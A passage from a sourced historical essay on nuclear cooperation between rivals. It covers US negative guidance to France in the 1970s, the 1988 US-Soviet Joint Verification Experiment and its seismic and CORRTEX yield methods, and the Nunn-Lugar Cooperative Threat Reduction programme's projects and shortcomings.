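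The method protected some secrets. The French could ask only about approaches they had already thought of, and the Americans could decline to answer. Jean Blancard, Galley's armaments chief, recalled that in the earlier exchanges on missiles Foster had spoken only in reply to questions, and had stopped when the questions went beyond what the two men had agreed.

Both governments also limited the number of people who knew about the help. Each had one point of contact, and engineers from private companies were not involved. Galley wanted no more than two or three French warhead specialists to meet the Americans. He said that in France he would present the American advice as conclusions from the country's own tests, or credit it to a good intelligence service. The Pentagon planned to keep a single file on the help, and Galley promised that there would be no written trace of it.

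Because so little was written down, it was hard to check that the advice stayed within bounds. The former officials told Ullman they had no confidence that anyone really knew what American scientists said to their French colleagues over lunch and dinner, once they had a basic licence to talk. *US Secretly Aided French Nuclear Program* (2020) quotes Burr's 2011 paper, which repeats this admission. Negative guidance depends on experts holding back most of what they know through hours of friendly conversation about a problem that interests them.

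The French also had to reveal far more than the Americans did. Galley offered to present all of France's atomic data in return for negative advice, and called this a sign of great trust in Foster. A rival would be much less willing to do that, so the method would probably work between rivals only for narrow questions that a country can ask without revealing the design of a whole weapon.

### From safety and old missiles to new ones

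The first French request, in December 1969, was for help with ballistic missiles, so the dates don't quite support the idea that safety talks grew into weapons work. In March 1971 Kissinger put advanced computers, missiles and nuclear safety to Nixon together. Nixon's decision on missiles, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971), ruled out anything that would give France "a distinct new capability". A separate memorandum covered safety.

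The safety talks had strict rules at first. The Americans told British diplomats that the talks would include no restricted data that the French did not already have. Guidance in *Cable from Holsey G. Handyside to Ronald I. Spiers* (Handyside, 1972) adds that Washington did not plan to tell the French it was keeping Britain informed. A year later, Kissinger asked Galley not to mention their discussions to the British.

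The missile exchanges followed an agreement of November 1971, which confined them to missiles that France already had. At San Clemente, Foster listed the problems the exchanges had fixed. One was plainly a safety problem, the danger of an accidental launch aboard a submarine. Another was a drifting gyroscope, which could force a submarine to take its bearings from the stars at the surface, where an enemy might find it. Engineers would call both repairs reliability work, but the second made the French force harder to destroy.

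The restriction to existing missiles then began to loosen. In July 1973, Galley suggested changing one word of the agreement, from "existing" systems to systems "in project". William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, observed that the new French requests meant going beyond a limit kept in earlier cooperation.

| Date | Nuclear safety | Missiles | Warhead design |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1971 | Nixon approves talks | Limited help with existing missiles | None |
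| March 1973 | No change | Protection against nuclear effects; facts about Soviet missile defences | None |
| September 1973 | Tentative agreement to help with underground testing | Tentative agreement to assess French plans for multiple warheads | Tentative agreement on negative guidance, then delay |
| March 1974 | Slowdown | Slowdown | No settled authority |
| June 1975 | Formal extension to underground testing | Help with hardening and multiple re-entry vehicles | Legal problem still open |

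The slowdown of 1974 came after France took an independent position at an energy conference in Washington. Summaries in the State Department's *France, 1973–1976* describe a Pentagon plan to postpone new initiatives and to freeze or slow both the missile and safety programmes. Because the two programmes were part of one political package, a dispute over energy policy held up work on preventing accidents. An official wrote in a note from the same month that French political leaders did not regard the safety programme as particularly valuable.

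Cooperation resumed in 1975, and Kissinger wanted to "dribble this out" to keep control and leverage. That June, President Gerald Ford extended the safety talks to underground testing in *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, which the State Department has published. Its stated purposes were to make French underground tests safer and to persuade France to stop testing in the atmosphere. The order covered technical information on containing an explosion and on the instruments for measuring it.

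In this case, safety cooperation expanded from preventing accidental detonations to also conducting deliberate ones without spreading fallout. This was worthwhile because atmospheric tests spread radioactive material well beyond the test site. But designers can also use the measurements that make tests safer to improve the next warhead.

### Was this aid to a weapons programme?

There is some evidence that negative guidance let the Americans keep their secrets, but very little evidence that it improved safety. Tertrais writes that, from what is publicly known, Washington never provided a warhead design or anything else that France could not have developed on its own. Galley gave Schlesinger five priorities in September 1973, and none of them concerned accidents. He wanted help with choosing a warhead approach, multiple warheads, missile design, ways of getting past Soviet defences, and intelligence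 on those defences.

The extension to underground testing fits the opposite reading, that a safety channel grows into help with capability. The rest of the history fits it less well, because missile help began alongside the safety talks and Nixon and Kissinger wanted a stronger French force from the start. The help therefore widened mostly through deliberate policy. An American government would not want to strengthen a rival's force in this way. The written limits still offer a lesson for dealing with rivals, because they proved weak once leaders wanted to go further. The ban on a "distinct new capability" lasted about four years before Ford approved help with multiple re-entry vehicles.

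Ullman and Burr both treat the programme as help with nuclear weapons. Ullman wanted to dispel the myth that the French force was "entirely homegrown", and said officials had got round the atomic energy laws by helping indirectly. Tertrais accepts most of the same facts and concedes that Washington may have violated the spirit of its own law, and at times the letter. But he disputes the idea that either government was secretly doing the opposite of what it said in public. France was already a recognised nuclear power, and it stayed technically more independent than Britain. He adds that the exchange on nuclear matters later went both ways, and that a 1985 agreement brought it into line with American law.

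The United States deliberately helped France build better missiles. Whether it did the same for warheads is harder to determine. According to the National Security Archive's announcement, it is unclear when negative guidance became available. In February 1975 Schlesinger was still saying that warhead discussions raised legal problems. That August the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, complained of slow progress and asked for negative guidance on submarines and multiple warheads. He later mentioned negative guidance in his memoirs.

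Galley never said that France needed help, so Tertrais's point that it could have managed alone does not settle whether it received aid. Galley wanted the weapons that France would otherwise build in 1984 to be ready by 1978 or 1979, and at a lower cost. The M-4, France's first submarine missile with multiple warheads, entered service in 1985. France therefore did not gain the five years Galley had hoped for, though the help may have saved money or prevented a longer delay.

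## The joint American and Soviet nuclear tests of 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 consisted of two underground nuclear tests, one in Nevada and one near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American and Soviet scientists measured both explosions, in the first joint work between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories. To protect restricted data, they could rely more on instruments that recorded the size of an explosion and very little else. In the secret work with France, American scientists protected such data mainly by watching what they said.

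The experiment was meant to settle a dispute, dating from the 1970s, over whether the United States could verify that the Soviet Union was complying with a treaty. It did not make either side's warheads safer, but it raised the same problem as sharing a safety device, because each side had to let the other's experts near a weapon without revealing how it worked.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. From 31 March 1976 it barred underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

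Ease of measurement was probably not why the negotiators chose the 150-kiloton limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 on arriving in Moscow. Kissinger then raised the offer because Schlesinger, the defense secretary, insisted on at least 150. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation recalls that his side had also rejected a more complex scheme, partly because it would have required strict monitoring that Moscow was unwilling to accept.

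So each country had to judge the other's tests from seismometers outside its borders. A protocol to the treaty would have made this easier. Once both countries ratified, each would hand over the yields of two past tests for every geologically distinct testing area, along with data on the rock. But the United States did not ratify. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban instead, and the Reagan administration said it could not measure Soviet yields well enough. This was partly because the Soviet Union did not have to share its data until both countries ratified. The two sides exchanged the data in June 1988.

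### Reading a yield from a seismogram

A seismologist estimates yield in two steps. The first is to measure the P wave, the earliest wave to arrive, at many stations and average the readings into a magnitude. The second is to convert the magnitude into kilotons with a calibration curve, which comes from explosions of known yield. For part of Shagan River, the main Soviet testing area near Semipalatinsk, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, derived this curve:

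magnitude = 4.483 + 0.787 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A test at the limit of 150 kilotons should therefore have a magnitude of about 6.20. For a magnitude of 6.30, (6.30 − 4.483) ÷ 0.787 = 2.309, and 10 to that power gives a yield of about 204 kilotons. Raising the magnitude by 0.1 raises the estimated yield by about a third.

The curve relating magnitude to yield depends on the rock under the test site. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan passes it on, so a Soviet test registers a higher magnitude than an American one of the same yield. Sykes puts the difference at 0.351 magnitude units. Without a correction, a Soviet test of 150 kilotons would be estimated at about 420 kilotons. American officials had known about this kind of error since the mid-1960s, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an American explosion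 in Alaska with an announced yield of 80.

Even so, the Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting in 1976 that Soviet explosions were well over the limit. In 1977 its scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. The constants the government used to estimate yields were secret. By Sykes's figures, applying half the correction would make a legal 150-kiloton test look like 250 kilotons. From 1981 until 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

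The estimates also had random error, which the government put at a factor of two, meaning that 95 out of 100 readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 could therefore be as large as 300. This was misleading because, as Lamb (1988) points out in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, a 300-kiloton test has only one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and two such tests have one chance in 1,600 of both being measured that low.

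Those odds cover only the random part of the error. If the correction for the rock is wrong, every yield estimate is off in the same direction, and measuring more tests doesn't reduce that error. The remedy is to calibrate the site by measuring at least one explosion there whose yield is known from another source.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in the executive summary of *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Test Ban Treaties* (1988) that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have estimated yields above 150 kilotons. The same methods gave estimates above 150 kilotons for about the same number of American tests. The office concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

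### A private project gets there first

In 1979 the United States proposed putting American seismometers at Obninsk, near Moscow, to learn about Soviet rock. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but by then it had invaded Afghanistan, and Washington decided that its new controls on technology exports ruled out sending the equipment.

The first American seismometers near the test site came instead from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group. In May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary stations around the site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not start again until February 1987, so the stations had no nuclear explosions there to record at first. The agreement also provided for chemical explosions of known size. One station picked up a blast equivalent to just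 ten tons of explosive from 255 kilometres away.

This work was much less sensitive than anything the weapons laboratories would do two years later, because the instruments recorded ground motion from outside the site and neither partner had to show the other a weapon. But Soviet negotiators had refused strict monitoring in 1974, and now Americans were recording beside the main test site. American universities followed with a larger joint programme in April 1988.

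In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the private work with 12 stations in the Soviet Union. Moscow seemed willing, but the Reagan administration rejected the idea, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

### Measuring a bomb with a cable

The administration wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that American scientists had developed in the 1970s. Technicians lower a coaxial cable into a second hole, called a satellite hole, drilled about ten metres from the shaft that contains the nuclear device. A recorder on the surface sends an electrical pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the level of the device upward. Each pulse bounces back from the crushed point, so the return times show how fast the cable is shortening.

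From there it is geometry. If the cable is a distance d to the side of the device and the shock has crushed a length x above the first point of contact, the radius of the shock wave is the square root of d² + x². A bigger bomb drives the shock outward faster. The Los Alamos Formula, as Lamb gives it, connects the two:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t ÷ W^(1/3))^0.475

R is the radius in metres, t the time since the explosion in milliseconds and W the yield in kilotons. Solving for the yield gives W = (R ÷ (6.29 × t^0.475))^5.714. Suppose the cable measures a shock wave radius of 15.1 metres after one millisecond. Then t^0.475 is 1 and 15.1 ÷ 6.29 is about 2.40, so the yield is 2.40^5.714, or about 149 kilotons.

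That large exponent makes the method very sensitive to the cable's position. If the surveyors had the radius wrong by a metre, the same calculation would give 101 kilotons at 14.1 metres or 215 kilotons at 16.1 metres. Crews therefore surveyed the holes with lasers or gyroscopes.

CORRTEX also infers yield from how rock moves, although officials called it a "direct" measurement. Its formula is an empirical fit, mostly to explosions in Nevada rock. It worked well for one 62-kiloton explosion in granite but gave only about 60 per cent of the true yield for a small explosion in loose sediment. Groups have also used different constants in the formula, and one group's changes were enough to shift its estimates by tens of per cent.

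### Two explosions and their secrets

Specialists from the weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987. The governments agreed in December that each would host one test with a yield between 100 and 150 kilotons, and they signed the detailed agreement in Moscow at the end of May 1988. Each let the other measure its explosion on site by both the shock-wave and seismic methods. In a White House statement at the Reagan Library (1988), the administration said it hoped to give Moscow the information needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX.

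The visitors could learn more than the yield. Lamb lists three ways in which a foreign team might pick up secrets:

- Its members would spend ten weeks or so at the site and could watch the preparations.
- They would need to examine the outside of the canister that held the device, because a long canister distorts the shock wave. For some experimental weapons, the shape alone could be revealing.
- Their cables would pick up the electromagnetic pulse of the explosion, and a detailed analysis of the pulse would show how the device was designed and how well it had worked.

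The last was the hardest to control by watching people, so the equipment had to provide the protection. The designers of the CORRTEX recorder built it not to capture this information, and Lamb noted that the United States could insist on the same for Soviet recorders in Nevada. The hosts could also require the visitors to put their electronics inside metal cages that block stray signals. The separate hole also helped by keeping the foreign cable out of the shaft with the bomb. Chemical analysis of the radioactive debris could also measure yield, but it can reveal so much about a weapon's design that governments did not usually consider it for treaties.

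Despite these precautions, the visitors still got close to the test container. A photograph taken at Semipalatinsk in August 1988 shows Soviet and American specialists standing together beside it before it went down the shaft.

The Nevada test, code-named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August with a device from Los Alamos. Siegfried Hecker, then the laboratory's director, described the day to Phippen for *Doomed to Cooperate* (2020). His staff had picked a device expected to yield very close to 150 kilotons. Sitting across from the Soviet scientists in the control room, he worried first that it might yield 200 kilotons, and then that it might not go off at all.

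The Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Seismologists who took no part in the experiment also estimated the test's yield. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) combined P waves with surface waves. *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River* (Ringdal and Marshall, 1989) calculated the yield of a single 1965 Soviet explosion from its crater, then used recordings from several countries to scale the other explosions against it. The on-site figures below come from press reports because the two governments kept the official ones secret.

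| Test | Measurement | Yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 17 August | American CORRTEX, cables in two holes | About 155 to 163 |
| Nevada, 17 August | Soviet seismic stations | 140 |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | American shock-wave measurement | 115 |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | Soviet shock-wave measurement | 122 |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | Sykes and Ekstrom, seismic | 113 |
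| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | Ringdal and Marshall, seismic | 113 to 117 |

The Nevada result was embarrassing for Washington. CORRTEX, the method it preferred, apparently showed that the United States had broken the treaty, while the method it had dismissed put the test within the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the planned yield had been 140 kilotons. American officials insisted that the test was below the limit. They were probably right, since CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate only to within about 30 per cent, and its readings of 155 to 163 kilotons are well within that range of 140.

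For the Soviet test, the highest figure is only 8 per cent above the lowest. Sykes and Ekstrom published after the on-site figures had appeared in the *New York Times*, but they used calibration curves from their earlier work, which left them little room to adjust their estimate. The comparison covers only one explosion, and Ringdal and Marshall warn that a 10 per cent error in the 1965 yield they used would shift all their estimates by 10 per cent.

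### Was CORRTEX needed?

After the second test, the White House said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive. The administration claimed that CORRTEX had an uncertainty factor of 1.3 at the Soviet site, compared with a factor of two for the seismic methods the United States then used.

That comparison understated the accuracy of seismology. The factor-of-two uncertainty applied to estimates from P waves alone, recorded abroad, from a site that no American had calibrated. Combining estimates from three independent kinds of wave, each with a factor-of-two uncertainty, reduces the random uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. The congressional analysts expected calibration to make seismic estimates comparable in accuracy to CORRTEX. Their advisory panel included Sykes, but also a geophysicist from Los Alamos, so this wasn't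 just the opinion of the treaty's supporters.

CORRTEX also needs weeks of drilling beside an announced test. It can't detect a secret one, so it would be useless for policing a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that this limitation appealed to the Reagan and Bush administrations, which used the dispute over 150 kilotons to put off negotiations on a total ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted such a ban and had its own seismic project to defend. But they also quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a ban. He wrote in 1988 that officials hoping to slow further limits on testing regarded the "inherent limitations of CORRTEX" as virtues.

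Moscow may have had its own motives. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that, after the testing pause failed to win over Washington, negotiators mainly wanted to avoid offending the Americans while pursuing bigger arms agreements.

The best argument for CORRTEX was that the Soviet site needed to be calibrated, and an on-site measurement was a good way to do it. Sykes, who preferred seismology, agreed that one or a few CORRTEX measurements could calibrate a poorly known site. But this argument supported only a few joint tests, and the administration was asking for routine use. The two governments had also exchanged the yields of five past tests at each site, which together with the 1988 experiment had already given seismologists much of the information they lacked.

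Outside seismologists did not get the official numbers, however. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued for them, and one of its scientists testified that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him Moscow was willing to publish them. The chief American negotiator said the two sides had never agreed to publish. A court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved. Both governments already had the data, so by then the secrecy mostly affected the people who could have checked Washington's accusations.

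### The protocol of 1990 and the people who met

The negotiators eventually included both methods. The new protocol, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), let each country use shock-wave and seismic measurements on any of the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. For tests above 35 kilotons, each country could inspect the site and take rock samples. A country that held few large tests had to open some of its smaller ones to shock-wave measurement, to build confidence in the arrangements and help the other side improve its own monitoring.

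In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September, and it came into force on 11 December. The new rights covered only tests at least 200 days after that date. The United States had spent years demanding the right to use CORRTEX, but the last Soviet test had taken place on 24 October, so American teams never used it on a Soviet explosion under the treaty.

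Sykes's later estimates mostly support the Soviet side. He estimated that five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 exceeded the limit, at 157 to 170 kilotons, but measurement error could explain the excess. He could not rule out that a few had exceeded the limit by about 10 per cent.

Several participants thought the personal contact mattered more than the measurements. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada and was certain that the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of the Snezhinsk laboratory, remembered an American at Semipalatinsk admitting that he had imagined Soviet people quite differently. Hecker recalled telling one of the Russians, at a steakhouse where the Americans often ate after a test, that everything had gone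 well. The man seemed unimpressed and said they ought to be doing joint science.

These recollections come from people who later worked together for years, and they may give those first meetings too much credit. The collapse of the Soviet Union would have given both sides reasons to cooperate even without them. But by the time it collapsed, weapons scientists from the two countries had already worked at each other's test sites, and in 1992 Hecker and his colleagues visited the Russian laboratories.

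## Cooperative Threat Reduction: paying to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons

Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) is the US programme, begun by the Nunn-Lugar law of 1991, to secure and dismantle weapons of the former Soviet Union. It was far bigger than any earlier American help to a rival. Kennedy's officials had described a nuclear weapons lock to Moscow, and American and Soviet scientists had exchanged measurements in 1988, but CTR supplied railcars, cutting tools and buildings.

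### The law and the umbrella agreement

In October 1991 Gorbachev asked Bush for a meeting of experts on how to move and destroy nuclear weapons. Two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar, wanted the United States to pay for some of the work. The Senate passed their bill by 86 votes to 8. Even *Nunn-Lugar Act*, an attack on the programme from the libertarian Cato Institute, attributes that margin to real alarm about the Soviet arsenal. Bush signed the bill on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

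The law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million from its existing budget. The Pentagon had to favour American suppliers and notify Congress 15 days before committing any of the money.

The Russian negotiator, Viktor Mikhailov, had led the Soviet technical team in Nevada in 1988 and now ran the Ministry of Atomic Energy. According to *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), the Pentagon's official history of the programme, he began by insisting that Russia needed no help and that, if it did accept any, no American would enter its weapons stores or plants. Russian deputies were suspicious too, and one remarked that the only free cheese is in a mousetrap. Mikhailov told them that Russia might have an accident while moving or dismantling warheads, and that without safe transport and storage it would have to stop dismantling them.

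The two governments signed the umbrella agreement on 17 June 1992. It set the legal terms for every later project, and the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992) put most of the legal risk on Russia:

- Russia could not sue the United States or its contractors for damage to Russian property or injury to Russian personnel, and it took responsibility for claims by third parties.
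- The United States paid no Russian taxes or customs duties on the aid.
- Russia could not pass the equipment to anyone else, or use it for another purpose, without written American consent.
- American officials could examine how Russia used the aid, "if possible at sites of their location or use", and could inspect the records for three years after the agreement ended.

The words "if possible" allowed Russia to refuse a visit, which caused trouble later. The agreement had a seven-year term, and the governments renewed it twice before it lapsed in 2013.

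Under the umbrella agreement, the Pentagon signed a separate agreement with a Russian ministry for each project, listing the equipment and capping the cost. It then hired contractors, mostly American, and sent auditors to check how Russia used the equipment. This kept cash out of Russian hands, but it was slow. In all of 1992, Russia received two shipments of protective blankets. William Moon, the junior official in charge of one shipment, booked his own hotel in Moscow and found a translator at the embassy on his way to meet the plane. The Pentagon lost $218 million of the first $400 million because it did not commit the money in time.

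### Bringing the warheads back to Russia

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had both short-range and long-range Soviet warheads on their soil. Russian officers had removed the nearly 3,900 short-range warheads by the middle of 1992, when almost no American equipment had arrived, so CTR contributed little to their removal.

The strategic warheads took longer. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) puts their number at 3,429. Harahan's figures, from arms control data, total 3,605: 1,980 in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and 225 in Belarus. The treaty attributed a set number of warheads to each type of missile, which may explain the difference.

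Moscow wanted the Soviet warheads in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine back, but the new governments had to agree. In Lisbon in May 1992, all three promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine then claimed to own the warheads on its territory and held out until 1994, when Russia promised it reactor fuel in return and both Russia and the United States offered security assurances. Ukraine also stood to gain American money for dismantling missiles and silos. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament's defence committee, thought a major reason Russia accepted the programme was that Nunn and Lugar were offering its neighbours money to do what Moscow wanted.

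A warhead's journey ran roughly like this:

1. Officers of the 12th Main Directorate, the branch of the Russian General Staff that looked after nuclear weapons, collected the warhead from the missile forces.
2. They put it in a Russian-made container and protected it with armoured blankets of nylon or kevlar, which could stop small-arms fire and gave some protection in a blaze.
3. A guarded train carried it to a depot in Russia. American kits added fire detectors, heat insulation and intrusion sensors to the railcars.
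4. Another train took it to a dismantling plant, usually the one that had built it.
5. Technicians there took it apart and sealed the plutonium and enriched uranium in containers for storage.

General Yevgeny Maslin, who commanded the directorate, considered the rail journey the most vulnerable part. A crash followed by a fire could set off the ordinary explosive in a warhead. In August 1992 the Pentagon agreed to spend up to $20 million on the railcars, and within 90 days Russia had shipped one to Sandia, where engineers designed the kit. A factory in Tver fitted the kits to 100 cargo cars and 15 guard cars between January 1994 and April 1996. The last warheads left the three countries in 1996, so many of them must have travelled in cars without the kits.

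NTI (2012), a foundation that Nunn helped start, says the three countries removed all their warheads within three years of agreeing to. Russia could probably have moved the warheads without the blankets and railcars, as it had moved the short-range ones, though at greater risk. Persuading Ukraine to give them up was harder, and American diplomacy and money probably mattered more there than the equipment.

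### What the programme destroyed

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the official totals as of May 2013, about a month before the umbrella agreement lapsed.

| Item | Total by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads deactivated | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 498 | 652 |
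| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers eliminated | 155 | 155 |
| Trainloads of warheads moved | 616 | 829 |

A warhead counted as "deactivated" was not necessarily destroyed. Americans could see dismantled submarines, but Mikhailov had refused to let them monitor any stage of warhead dismantling. The totals also include weapons that arms control treaties already obliged Russia to eliminate, so they don't show how many would have remained without American money. The money surely sped up the work in years when the Russian state could hardly pay for it. Russian requests for help increased after the rouble collapsed in 1998.

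Congress gave the programme $5.1 billion from fiscal year 1992 to 2003, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* (2003). The money covered seven countries and both chemical and nuclear weapons. By 2012, the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* put American spending on all work of this kind at over $1 billion a year, across three departments.

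About 25 years after the Senate became alarmed about the security of Soviet weapons, Hecker wrote in *Epilogue* that nobody had stolen, sold or diverted a Russian nuclear weapon. He gave much of the credit to the weapons laboratories, one of which he had led.

### Weapons uranium as reactor fuel

Dismantling a warhead leaves uranium that can be used in another warhead. In February 1993, the United States agreed to buy fuel for civilian power reactors that Russia would make by diluting about 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons. The *Russian-U.S. agreement concerning the disposition of highly enriched uranium* was a commercial deal, separate from CTR.

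Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. The weapons material contained 90 per cent or more, and most reactors run on less than 5. To turn one tonne of 90 per cent uranium into fuel at 4.4 per cent, a Russian plant would have to mix it with about 29.5 tonnes of uranium at 1.5 per cent ((90 − 4.4) ÷ (4.4 − 1.5)), which would produce about 30 tonnes of fuel. A state would have to enrich that fuel again to make a bomb from it.

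The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. By that measure, 500 tonnes of uranium enriched to 90 per cent was enough for 18,000 bombs.

The agreement called for deliveries over 20 years, with at least 10 tonnes of weapons uranium a year for the first five years and at least 30 a year after that. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted 1,487 tonnes of reactor fuel delivered from 1995 to 1998. Each tonne of weapons uranium makes 30 tonnes of fuel, so these deliveries used about 50 tonnes of weapons uranium. The deal had therefore started late but was moving at about the planned rate. The National Security Archive noted at the time that the final shipment left for the United States in November 2013.

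The deal outlasted several quarrels between the two governments, probably because Russia earned hard currency from it and American power companies got fuel. It also required little trust, since American monitors had to follow the uranium only once Russia made it available for dilution, when it was no longer part of a weapon.

### The store at Mayak

The plutonium was harder to sell. In January 1992 a Russian military engineer told the Americans that the main bottleneck in dismantling warheads was a lack of storage for what came out of them. The Pentagon agreed to help design a storage facility, which Russia was to build and pay for. After a 1993 explosion at a plutonium plant in Tomsk-7 and opposition from local residents, the Russian ministry moved the project to Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals.

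As late as 1998, the facility was planned to hold 50,000 containers of material from about 12,500 warheads, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mayak Fissile Material Storage Facility* (1998). By then the Russian government had decided it could not afford the construction, and Mikhailov had appealed to the American defense secretary, William Perry. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* records that Russia never paid the $275 million it had agreed to contribute. Congress eventually limited the building to one wing, with room for 25,344 containers. The Pentagon had already bought containers for the second wing, and 6,240 of them went into storage in Barstow, California.

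By July 2003 the United States had spent $372.8 million on the storage building at Mayak and its containers without a firm promise of what Russia would put inside. The inspector general found that the agreements neither committed Russia to fill the building nor gave the Americans enough access to check its contents. The United States wanted evidence that the plutonium came from weapons, because otherwise it might be paying to store any Russian plutonium. But measuring the radiation from a sealed container can reveal the composition and shape of a weapon part, which Russia kept secret. The two sides had solved a similar problem at the test sites in 1988 by designing the recorder so that it couldn't capture such details, but they negotiated over the measurements at Mayak for years while the building went up.

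Two other American projects reduced the need for the store. Uranium that Russia sold as fuel did not need to be stored there, and in 2000 the two governments agreed that Russia would take 25 tonnes of plutonium back out of Mayak and use it in reactors. Some Russians objected to the store on other grounds. In 2004 Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported on a letter to President Putin from a critic named Maximov, who thought it dangerous to put so much bomb material in one place.

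### The fuel plant at Krasnoyarsk

Russia also asked for help with 30,000 tonnes of heptyl, a toxic liquid fuel that it had to drain from missiles before destroying them. The Pentagon first offered incinerators, then decided to pay for a plant that would turn the fuel into commercial chemicals. In 1995 it hired the American company Thiokol. The Moscow Times' *Peanut Butter Process To Defuse Toxic Fuel* reported that the same chemistry was used to make peanut butter.

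In February 2002, after the plant at Krasnoyarsk had been built, Russian officials told the Pentagon that there was no fuel for it to process. Russia had used the fuel, heptyl, to launch commercial satellites. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002), the United States had spent $95.5 million on plants for the fuel and its oxidiser that would not serve their purpose. It was spending another $197,000 a month to guard and maintain the unused Krasnoyarsk plant.

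The inspector general blamed the way the agreement was drafted. It did not require Russia to hand over any fuel, did not give the Americans adequate access and provided no remedy if Russia failed to perform. The Pentagon had also supplied 670 tank containers for the fuel but had not inspected them since June 1999, so nobody noticed where the fuel was going.

The United States should have foreseen this. In September 1993, a month after the Pentagon signed its agreement on destroying missiles, another part of the US government signed one that let Russia sell satellite launches, which created a market for heptyl. The Krasnoyarsk plant wasted American taxpayers' money, but the programme's security aim was not harmed, because burning the fuel in satellite launches kept it out of missiles just as converting it into chemicals would have. Taxpayers also lost money on a plant for solid rocket motors,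 on which the Pentagon spent $99.7 million before Russia stopped the project because it could not obtain the land.

### Did American money free Russian funds for new weapons?

Critics of the programme argued that if the Pentagon paid to dismantle old submarines, Moscow could spend the savings on new missiles. Russia did keep building missiles, and in 1997 it began deploying a new intercontinental model, the Topol-M.

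Defenders answered that the aid came as equipment and services, which nobody can spend on a missile. That addresses theft, but the aid could still free up the recipients' own money for weapons, just as free groceries leave a family more money for other things.

Aid frees only the money that the recipient would otherwise have spent on the same job. Suppose a dismantling job costs $100 million and Russia would have spent $30 million on it. If the United States pays the full cost, Russia has $30 million more for other purposes, and $70 million worth of dismantling gets done that otherwise would not. If Russia would not have funded the job at all, the aid gives it no extra money to spend elsewhere.

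No budget records what Russia would have spent without American help, but individual projects give some hints. Mikhailov told the Russian parliament in 1992 that the first $100 million would relieve an "already stressed" budget, which supports the critics. So does Krasnoyarsk, where Russia sold launches that used fuel it had moved and stored partly with American equipment. The evidence from Mayak is less clear. Russia had promised to pay and did not, so American money may have replaced Russian money. But Russia withdrew as its revenues were collapsing, and it might not have built the storage facility at all without American help.

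The objection applied more strongly to the uranium deal than to CTR, because the deal paid Russia in cash. The agreement provided for Russia to spend "a portion" of the proceeds on things like reactor safety and environmental clean-up, and Russia could spend the rest as it chose.

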